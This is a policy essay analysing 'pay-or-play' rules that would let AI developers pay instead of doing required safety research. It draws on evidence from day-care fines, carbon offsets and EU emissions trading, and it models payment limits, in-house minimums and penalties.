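The calculations so far treat a developer as a buyer that compares the cost of doing research with the price of not doing it. But some people at AI companies do safety research because they believe they should, and letting companies pay to skip it might weaken that belief. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from Israeli day-care centers, where parents picked up their children late more often when they had to pay for it.

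### Paying to be late

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, and added any fines to the monthly bill. Twelve weeks later, these centers dropped the fine without explanation.

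| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high afterward. The small further rise in the last four weeks could easily be chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. Parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Their contract with the center didn't mention late pickups, so before the fine they might have feared that a center would eventually exclude a child whose parents were late too often. Alternatively, parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they now saw themselves as buying childcare, for about what a babysitter charged for half an hour, rather than taking advantage of a patient teacher.

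A company may not feel guilty about neglecting safety, but it can still learn from a price how the government will respond. A developer that neglects safety today doesn't know what the government would do, and may fear losing public contracts or the right to release its next model. If the law sets a payment of $1 million per missing unit, the developer knows that it would only have to pay.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment and recorded each family's behavior. Lateness rose again, most of all in families that had often been late before the fine. If companies behave the same way, the option to pay would do the most harm at the developers that already care least about safety.

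### Fines and payments that worked

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, where late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents could not conclude that a small bill was the worst penalty they faced. Officials had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The 40 percent drop is large, though the figures compare only one year with the next.

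Other researchers described the Israeli day-care situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. The answers suggested that a fine would reduce lateness, and that lateness would return to its old level once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found a similar deterrent effect among real drivers, who ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. The Israeli fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels at the time of the day-care study, a hundred times the fine for late parents.

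Rewards have also produced mixed results. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and about 51 percent said yes. When the question included compensation of roughly $2,000 to $6,500 a year for each resident, only about 25 percent did. Raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. But in a randomized choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced people's tendency to accept the benefits of nuclear energy but refuse a waste site nearby.

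Payments for protecting nature have mostly worked while they lasted, without harming conservation behavior after they stopped. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments with 2,894 farmers, fishers and other people who live from natural resources, but they doubt that the experiments are realistic enough to settle the question. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found lasting damage to voluntary cooperation across eight laboratory experiments in which people could either cooperate freely or follow a contract with incentives.

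Economists call this effect motivation crowding-out. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, survey the evidence and conclude that it is real, though they describe a long dispute among psychologists over how to combine the experiments. In their model, a person chooses an amount of effort P, and somebody else applies a reward or penalty of strength E. The effect on effort is

dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

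The denominator is positive because each additional unit of effort costs more and is worth less than the one before. C_PE is how much the penalty changes the cost of one more unit of effort. A penalty for shirking lowers the relative cost of effort, so C_PE is negative, which on its own raises effort. B_PE is how much the penalty changes the benefit the person gets from that unit. If the penalty weakens the person's own motivation, B_PE is also negative, and effort falls when the loss in benefit is larger than the reduction in cost.

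Suppose developer B's next unit of research costs $0.02q million after q units, and its managers value each unit at $0.8 million because they believe in the work. Without any rule, B does 40 units. Having to pay $0.6 million per missing unit should raise that to 70. But if the payment made the managers stop caring, B would do only 30, fewer than with no rule. With a payment of $1 million, B would do 90 units if its managers still cared and 50 if they didn't. So a complete loss of conviction reduces research below its original level only if the payment per missing unit is less than the value the managers had placed on each unit.

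### A price permits and a sanction forbids

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. According to Living Economics, a person's costs jump under a sanction when they cross from legal to illegal behavior, while a price has no such jump.

The jump in the penalty at the floor protects against mistakes in setting the rate. Suppose the regulator means to charge $1 million per missing unit but sets the rate at $0.8 million. If developers face only that charge, total research by the three falls from 175 units to 140. If a developer that misses its floor must also pay a $150 million penalty for breaking the law, each developer does its 100 units at either rate. Even C, which has the most to gain from falling short, would save only about $128 million, less than the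 penalty.

Cooter argues that lawmakers should use a sanction when they know what behavior they want but not how much harm a deviation does, and a price when they know the harm but not the right behavior. With safety research, they know neither very well. To set a price, they would have to value each missing unit of research, which depends on the chance that it would have prevented a catastrophe. Choosing a reasonable minimum amount of research seems easier, so the argument mildly favors a sanction.

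A sanction also needs to be large, or companies will treat it as a price, as carmakers did with the American fuel-economy fine.

### Can anyone buy their way out of a duty?

The moral objection doesn't depend on whether payments change behavior. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compares pollution charges to the indulgences that the medieval church sold to sinners who wanted less punishment after death. *Market Based Solutions* describes one complaint, that the seller doesn't own what it sells. Just as the church had no right to sell God's forgiveness, a government has no right to sell the destruction of nature. A government that accepted money in place of safety research would also be accepting a risk on behalf of people in other countries, who had no say.

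The philosopher Michael Sandel made a related argument against pollution trading in 1997. When a community fines a polluter, it condemns the pollution, but a fee makes pollution just another business expense. He imagined a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and considers the fine a fair price for the convenience. Sandel also worried that rich countries would buy their way out of a sacrifice everybody was supposed to share.

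Economists replied that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself. Everyone who heats a home causes some emissions, and the harm comes from the total. If a price brings the total down at the lowest cost, it leaves more money for other good purposes. In *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (2024), the economist Heutel and the philosopher Kelleher don't think economists who recommend such prices are doing something wrong, but they reject the idea that the recommendation is free of ethical assumptions.

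The economists' reply suits safety research that every developer can use, but it is much weaker for work on a developer's own models. A carmaker can't meet its duty to test its own brakes by paying for tests of another company's brakes, however cheap those tests are.

People who work on AI safety have had a similar argument about their own careers. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that employees of AI companies could offset the harm of capability research by pledging part of their pay to safety causes. Another guessed that the right amount would average about 100 percent of salary. Their reasoning was that safety work does much more good than capability work does harm, but is hard to buy. Several others rejected the idea, arguing that no donation could make up for helping to build something that might end the world, and that a pledge to "safety causes" would not guarantee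 any good.

One critic pointed out that employees who give to a cause they believe in have a new reason to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks. This critic preferred that employees pledge everything they earn above about $100,000 to a charity they don't care about, so that a high salary would no longer be a reason to stay. A developer's managers could have the same problem as the donors. The more the company earned from racing ahead, the more safety research it could pay for elsewhere, and the better the managers could feel about racing.

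### Do companies that buy offsets do less themselves?

Experiments on parents and villagers may not tell us much about companies. Frey and Jegen themselves would not be surprised if firms in competitive markets showed no crowding-out. Carbon offsets provide some evidence about companies, because many companies buy them without being legally required to.

Trove Research reported in 2023 that companies that bought substantial amounts of carbon credits were cutting their own emissions by about 6 percent a year, compared with 3 percent for companies that didn't. Ecosystem Marketplace, which publishes information about the carbon market, found the same year that buyers were 1.8 times as likely as other companies to be reducing their emissions. Both organizations work closely with the carbon market, but they compared thousands of companies and reached similar results.

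The results don't show that buying credits encourages companies to cut emissions. Committed companies might cut their emissions by 8 percent a year if they couldn't buy credits but by only 6 percent when they can, while indifferent companies cut theirs by 3 percent and never buy any. Buyers would then be cutting emissions twice as fast as other companies, even though credits had made them do less. The comparison does rule out the idea that most buyers use credits as a cover for doing nothing.

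A better test would follow companies that started or stopped buying offsets for reasons unrelated to their climate plans. In 2022 the airline easyJet announced that it would stop offsetting its flights and concentrate on reducing its own emissions, for example with more efficient aircraft. This case doesn't quite meet that test, since the decision was part of easyJet's climate plan, but it suggests that offsetting and cutting emissions competed for attention and money, at least at easyJet.

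Voluntary offset buyers are also an optimistic model for developers that use pay-or-play, because these buyers do more than the law requires, whereas a developer that makes an alternative compliance payment has decided to do less research than its floor. Whether the buyers' offsets represent real reductions is a separate problem.

### What could change inside an AI developer

No AI developer has had the option to pay instead of doing required safety research, so there is no direct evidence of how that option would affect a developer. The harms described here are inferences from other settings.

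The option to pay could take away safety researchers' best argument for compute. Under a strict floor, the head of safety can warn the chief executive that the company will break the law unless the team gets another 10,000 chips. If the company can pay instead, the finance department will ask what those chips could earn elsewhere, and the head of safety will have to argue on financial grounds against teams that bring in revenue.

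Managers might also treat the matter as settled once the company has paid. A board whose lawyers say the company is in full compliance has less reason to ask how much research its own staff did, or whether it was enough. Voluntary research could fall too. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that incentives often succeed in encouraging the good deed they reward but may draw effort away from others. A developer that used to do 8 percent might come to see a required minimum of 5 percent as enough. Any minimum could have that effect, but the option to pay also lets the developer do less than 5 percent.

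The loss of skill would probably take longest to repair. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research also builds "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge and apply it. They warned that if a company stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may later fail to notice what it is missing.

Suppose developer C can use other developers' research only in proportion to its own. When C does 100 units, each unit of the others' research adds 0.5 units to its protection, and when C does 25 units, each adds only 0.125. If all three developers do 100 units, C's protection is 200. With a payment of $1 million, A does 100 units, B 50 and C 25. C's protection would then be 25 + 0.5 × 150, or 100, if it could still use outside research as well as before. Because it can't, its protection is only about 44. Research paid for by the shared fund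 would not help C much either, because C would have trouble using the results.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on manufacturers, and nobody seems to have measured absorptive capacity in AI safety. AI agents that can read a published method and apply it might make up for some of the missing staff, but somebody at C would still have to know which methods to ask for and whether they worked.

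### OpenAI's 20 percent

A company's commitment can also weaken when there is no option to pay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the safety team that OpenAI announced with its 20 percent pledge. Both resigned in May 2024. Haykel quotes Leike's explanation that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

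Even if the pledge covered safety work throughout the company, as OpenAI maintains, Leike's account is direct evidence that safety researchers at a leading developer had to compete for compute and sometimes lost. Haykel describes another sign of commercial pressure from the same year. OpenAI's staff reportedly rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to stay ahead of competitors, and an analysis after the launch found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed.

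A payment option can't have caused any of this, since OpenAI didn't have one. If the case is typical, developers have less commitment for a price to weaken than the day-care study might suggest. Where a safety team's only protection is a promise that nobody checks, even a modest payment would strengthen its position, because managers would have to pay if they gave its chips to another team. The option to pay does the most damage where it replaces a minimum that the government would otherwise have enforced.

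### How a weak rule can lower total safety

A company may also do less because it expects somebody else to do the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first invests in the model's performance and safety, and the specialist can then add to both. They share the revenue, which rises with the finished product's performance and safety. Each bears its own costs, which rise with the square of what it adds. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either company, and a company that can't profitably meet it leaves the market.

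In the simplest example, each company receives half the revenue, and a unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, the developer contributes 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25. The developer's profit from safety is

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have 0.45 units of safety, slightly less than the two companies already provide. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.45 units but still makes a profit overall. The developer's profit from safety rises to 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.225. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect.

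Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs have this quadratic form and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation, at least one weak rule for specialists backfires. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in their model. Suitable minimums for both companies can increase safety and both companies' profits, because each can then rely on the other to meet its minimum.

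This is a theoretical result that nobody has observed at an AI company. The model leaves out catastrophes, rival developers and the option to pay. A safety floor would also apply to developers, and the model predicts no backfiring in that case. But the developer's reason for cutting back, that somebody else will have to fill the gap, still applies. If a shared fund paid outside researchers to test every AI model after its release, a developer could save money by testing less before release, and the public would already be using the AI model by the time anyone found the problems.

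## Which rules could keep the obligation meaningful?

Lawmakers could let developers pay for missing research but limit how much of the floor they may cover that way. Suppose developers A, B and C again owe 100 units each and can pay $1 million for each missing unit. With no limit, they do 175 units in total. If each may pay for at most 25 units, they do 225 in total, credits trade at about $1.29 million, and the shared fund receives $75 million.

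### A limit on payments

| Most units each developer may pay for | Units done | Credit price | Paid into the fund | Developers' total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | $1.71m | $0 | $257m |
| 6 | 282 | $1.61m | $18m | $245m |
| 25 | 225 | $1.29m | $75m | $220m |
| 42 or more | 175 | $1.00m | $125m | $213m |

A limit of 25 produces 50 more units than unlimited payment and costs only $7 million more, because developers pay the fund $50 million less. A also pays the fund, even though it does 129 units, because each $1 million payment frees a credit that it can sell for $1.29 million. If the law barred sellers of credits from paying the fund, the three developers would do 250 units.

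The limit protects against lawmakers setting the payment too low, as Maryland's did for renewable power, but it also removes the price ceiling on credits. If every unit became four times as expensive, an unlimited $1 million payment would keep the credit price at $1 million, but developers would do only 44 units. With a limit of 25, they would still do 225, at a credit price of more than $5 million.

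California limits carbon offsets in a similar way. The *Quantitative Usage Limit on Designated Compliance Instruments* (California Code of Regulations, 2024) let companies cover up to 8 percent of their emissions with offsets through 2020 and 4 percent from 2021 to 2025. The limit rose to 6 percent in 2026, and at most half of that may come from projects without direct environmental benefits in the state. The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest* doesn't list the limit among the rules the board amended this year, so 6 percent still applies.

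Offsets for six percent of a company's emissions can replace a large part of its required cut. California's supply of emission permits will fall by 11 percent a year until 2030, according to ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026). A company that had to go from 100 tonnes to 89 could instead go to about 95 and cover the rest with offsets, making only about half of the cut itself. The EU's 2040 target is similar. It is a 90 percent cut from 1990 levels, of which up to five percentage points may come from international credits from 2036, according to the European Parliament's *EU climate law*. If Europe used all five, its own emissions would be 50 percent higher, at 15 percent of the 1990 level instead of 10.

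A limit on payments in place of safety research should therefore depend on how much new research the floor requires. If C would do 60 units anyway, a floor of 100 requires 40 more, and paying instead of doing 25 units would replace over half of that new research.

Under a 2025 California law, each offset a company uses also removes one permit from the next year's supply, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of New Updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026). The amended rules took effect on September 1, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). Lawmakers could copy the offset rule by adding the units developers pay for each year to the next year's floors. If developers paid for 75 units every year, they would do 225 themselves in the first year and 300 in each later year.

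Meng (2026), in *Alternative Implementation for Offsets Under the Cap*, asks whether California should remove permits before or after companies use offsets. For AI, adjusting the obligation beforehand seems better. If each developer had a floor of 125 units and could pay instead of doing 25 of them, the developers would produce 300 units of research from the first year. They would spend $257 million on research and pay $75 million into a fund for further research. The total, $332 million, is $18 million less than they would spend doing 100 units each without trading.

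CARB (2026) reports nearly 100 percent compliance over the program's 13 years. But a company also counts as compliant if it submits an offset that represents no real reduction in emissions, so the compliance rate is weak evidence of the quality of what companies bought.

### A minimum that each developer must do itself

A limit on payments still lets C buy much of its research from others. With the limit of 25, C does 32 units, pays for 25 and buys 43 credits. Lawmakers could also require each developer to do at least 50 units in-house.

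| | A does | B does | C does | Credit price | Developers' total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit of 25 | 129 | 64 | 32 | $1.29m | $220m |
| The same, plus 50 units in-house | 117 | 58 | 50 | $1.17m | $227m |

The total stays at 225 units, because C's extra 18 replace 18 that A and B would have done. C needs fewer credits, so the price of credits falls. A's bill rises by about $6 million and C's by $3 million, while B's falls by $2 million. If transfer is one half, C's protection rises from 129 to 138 units. That is still far below the 200 it would have if each of the three developers did 100 units itself, but C also keeps more people who can apply outside research.

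The economic case for such a minimum depends on how trading affects harm that regulators can't measure. *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero, 2004) studies a market in Santiago, Chile, that covered about 600 boilers, ovens and other sources of soot and dust. Officials didn't know how many hours each source ran, so they required it to hold permits for the most it could emit. If a boiler that runs 1,000 hours a year sells a permit to a similar one that runs 8,000, the number of permits stays the same, but the second boiler emits eight times as much pollution with that permit as the first would have.

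Trading safety credits could do the same if C has many more users than A, or more dangerous models. Where permits might move toward more harmful sources, Montero suggests that companies should trade freely but each meet a minimum standard. In some cases in the model, this combination beats either trading or fixed standards alone, but in others the minimum adds nothing because it forces work on the companies for which it is most expensive. The minimum is therefore worth its $7 million if C's own research helps C's users much more than A's research does, as seems likely for fixes and safeguards.

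British nuclear plants have a minimum of this kind, although their regulator doesn't express it as a number. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, describes what a plant's operator may leave to contractors. The operator can hire them for safety work but remains responsible for safety. It must keep enough expertise to decide what work it needs, supervise that work and judge the result. If a contractor writes the safety case, the formal argument that a plant is safe, the operator must be able to challenge the assumptions and lead the presentation to the regulator, but it doesn't have to be able to repeat the detailed analysis.

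Each operator must justify the size of its own team. A competence test like this is closer to what C's users need than a fixed 50 units, because C could do 50 units of easy work and still be unable to judge what it buys. But inspectors would need to know a lot about AI research, and a developer would probably argue that a very small team was enough. A fixed minimum is easier to enforce, and inspectors could add the competence test as they gained experience.

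### Which work could a developer buy?

ONR counts contractors as in-house if they work inside the organization, under its rules and training. That would be a sensible precedent for AI, because whether the work concerns C's models matters more to C's users than who employs the researchers. C could hire an outside company to test its models, but it should not be able to replace those tests with a credit for tests of A's models.

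| Work | Could C buy a credit for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General research that anyone can read and use | Yes | C can apply the results |
| Published tests and tools | Yes | They often work on other developers' models |
| Testing C's models before release | No | Tests of A's models don't reveal C's faults |
| Fixing C's models and improving their safeguards | No | Most fixes and safeguards protect one system |
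| Published studies of the inside of A's models | Partly | Some findings carry over and others don't |

This split would allow specialization where it does the least harm and keep most of the gain from it. A could do more of the general research, which it does cheaply, while each developer would remain responsible for its own product. The split would also make the AI Futures Project's preferred publication rule less likely to keep a developer's newest code out of safety experiments, because lawmakers could require publication only for work that earns credits and let auditors check the in-house work privately.

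General research is hardest to separate from in-house work when a single project includes both. Suppose A spends ten units finding out why its newest model deceives users. Six go into a method that any developer could use and four into repairing A's model. A would want to call all ten general research, since only general research can earn credits. If it had not yet met its in-house minimum, it might prefer to call all ten in-house work. An auditor could divide the project by its chip-hours, but the same experiment often serves both purposes. The law could let A choose one category for each project and forbid it to count any unit twice. That would prevent the worst abuse but would not settle which category the work belongs in.

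Running safeguards, such as software that monitors a model in use, should not count toward the in-house minimum. The compute they need grows with the number of customers, so a company with a successful product could meet the minimum without doing any new research. Running safeguards should be a separate duty, with no option to pay instead.

### A penalty that doesn't cancel the debt

In the EU's emissions trading system, a company that hands in too few permits pays a penalty and still owes the missing permits the following year. The directive, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), sets the penalty at €100 a tonne and raises it with consumer prices. The penalty for 2023 was €128.71, according to Germany's emissions trading authority, DEHSt (2024). If a permit cost €150 and paying the penalty cancelled the obligation, paying about €129 would be cheaper than complying. Under the EU rule, the company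 would also have to buy the missing permit.

The exact rate matters less if developers still owe a missed unit after paying for it. If A, B and C could settle each missing unit for $0.5 million, they would do only about 88 units. If they paid $0.5 million and still owed the unit, they would gain by missing it only if they expected its cost to fall by more than $0.5 million within a year. Developers might even want a strict rule. In the race model summarized in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, they may prefer more severe penalties if these stop competitors from cutting safety.

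Shortfalls have been rare in Germany. DEHSt reports binding fines of about €2.67 million for 2013 to 2020, equivalent to about 25,000 tonnes at the rates of those years. But those companies could buy permits in a large market. In a market with five developers, C might find nobody willing to sell and then owe a penalty for a shortage it could not prevent. Allowing some payments that cancel the debt, such as the 25 units in the example, would give C an alternative to buying credits. The stricter penalty would apply to any shortfall beyond that.

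The debt also has to grow with the developer. Suppose a developer with one million chips misses its floor by one percentage point, or 10,000 chips. In Gan's scenario it has four million chips a year later, and 10,000 would be only a quarter of a percent of its total. It should then owe the full percentage point, or 40,000 chips.

A developer that expects the race to be over within a year may not care what it owes afterward. The EU has stronger measures for companies that keep falling short. It can ban an airline from operating, and its members can keep a shipping company's vessels out of their ports after two or more consecutive failures. The equivalent for AI would be to forbid a developer to release a new model until it had done the missing research. That could be very expensive, so the regulator would have to be fairly sure the developer had fallen short.

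In Germany, if a company handed in permits to match its verified report and somebody later finds an error in the report, the company owes the missing permits but no penalty. A regulator of safety research could adopt the same rule, since honest measurement errors might be several percentage points. Deliberately false reports would still need a heavy fine.

### Old credits and doubtful ones

EU emission permits issued since 2013 never expire. Saving them does little harm, since a tonne emitted this year does about as much damage as one emitted a few years later. The EU was stricter with offsets and gave companies until March 31, 2015 to exchange international credits that came from emission cuts made before 2013.

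Safety credits should probably expire within a year or two, mainly because developers' computing capacity grows. If a credit counted as one percentage point of the floor, a developer could earn it by assigning 10,000 chips to safety research and use it a year later to avoid assigning 40,000. Counting credits in chip-hours would solve most of this problem, since the same credit would then cover only a quarter of a point. An expiry date would also stop a developer from saving several years of credits and doing almost no safety research in the year it builds its most dangerous model.

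A short credit life discourages early research, which is the most valuable kind in Gan's model. If A could sell extra units only in the year it did them, it would have less reason to start before other developers needed credits. Letting credits last one year beyond the year of the research would be a reasonable compromise. Credits might still become almost worthless just before they expired, which would make A's income less predictable.

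A regulator could count credits that may represent no new research as less than a full unit each, but this discount can drive out the good credits. If half of all credits were empty, requiring two for every missing unit would fix the total only if that share stayed the same. Suppose A would have to spend $1 million on each new unit, while another seller offers credits for research it was going to do anyway. If C will pay $1.29 million per missing unit and needs one credit for each, both sell. If C needs two, a credit is worth about $0.65 million to it. That is less than A spends, so A stops selling and C buys only empty credits.

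A discount works better when it applies to a visibly doubtful type of research, such as work that customers already demand. Similarly, in Montero's model of pollution permits, changing the scale on which officials count everyone's emissions makes no difference, because officials can adjust the number of permits to match, and the harmful trades remain.

The regulator could instead cancel credits that turn out to be bad. Washington State's Department of Ecology (2025) updated its rules for invalidating offset credits last year. If C had to replace any canceled safety credit, it would have a reason to check A's work before buying. But C would also have to pay for somebody else's mistake, and it might pay less for even good credits from small or new sellers.

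### Publishing who paid and who did the work

Under EU law, governments must publish the names of companies that hand in too few emissions permits, but this has not always prevented further shortfalls. DEHSt's list shows that Germany first named Rossiya Airlines in February 2017, for 2013 and 2014, and that the airline fell short again for 2019. Publication can also be slow, because Germany can name a company only after a binding payment order. It named Aeroflot for 2013 almost five years later. In AI, a five-year-old shortfall would concern models that nobody uses any more.

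The EU also publishes some information about companies that comply. For each airline covered by international offsetting rules, it reports the emissions the airline had to offset and how many credits of each type it used. This is a better precedent for pay-or-play, because a developer that pays has broken no law. In the example with a 50-unit minimum, C's entry would show 100 units owed, 50 done, 25 bought as credits and 25 paid for instead of done. The entry should also name the sellers and describe their work, so that outside researchers could check whether it was useful to C.

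Publishing each developer's figures is cheap and would make it harder for a developer to present itself as a leader in safety while others did its research. However, customers may not care, and rivals could learn how a developer divides its chips. An airline that flies very few routes can ask the EU to combine its figures with those of other airlines on the grounds that publishing them separately would harm its business. With only five developers, a similar exemption could hide almost everything, so a safety floor shouldn't have one.

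### Two simpler rules

Each of these rules gives the regulator something else to administer. Lawmakers could avoid most of them by allowing no payments or credits. Doing 100 units each would then cost the three developers $350 million, compared with $227 million under the version with a payment limit and an in-house minimum. In return, nobody would have to set a payment, run a fund or find out whether a seller would have done the research anyway. The safety team at C would also keep its best argument for getting compute.

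Fixed requirements become more attractive when developers' costs are similar, because trading then saves little. In one of Montero's cases, fixed standards alone beat trading alone, and the two combined did slightly better than either. The main disadvantage of fixed requirements is that C must complete expensive units that A could complete for much less. If C lacked good researchers, it might also spend the money on useless experiments.

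The other simple rule is a levy on every developer, with no safety floor. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible tools but recommends minimum shares of compute. A levy based on the number of chips would not require defining safety research inside companies, so they would have no reason to relabel other work as safety research. The fund's income would also be steadier.

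But the fund would have to buy far more research. If the developers would do 90 units between them without any rule, the fund would need to buy 210 from outside to reach 300, almost three times the 75 missing units under the limited payment option. It would still lack the access that developers have to their own models, and politicians could redirect the money. California did this with the revenue from permits it sells at its price ceiling. The state once had to spend that money on offsets, but under the 2025 law it goes into a fund that the legislature can use to lower energy costs.

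Lawmakers could also combine a levy with a smaller floor that allows no substitutes. If each developer had to do 50 units on its own models, the three would spend $87.5 million. A levy of about $140 million would bring their total cost to $227 million, the same as under the version with credits. At $1 million a unit, the fund could buy 140 units, for a total of 290 without a credit market. The credit version would produce 300 if its fund bought all 75 missing units. If outside research cost $2 million a unit, however, the levy version would produce 220 units and the credit version about 262, because the credit version depends less on the fund.
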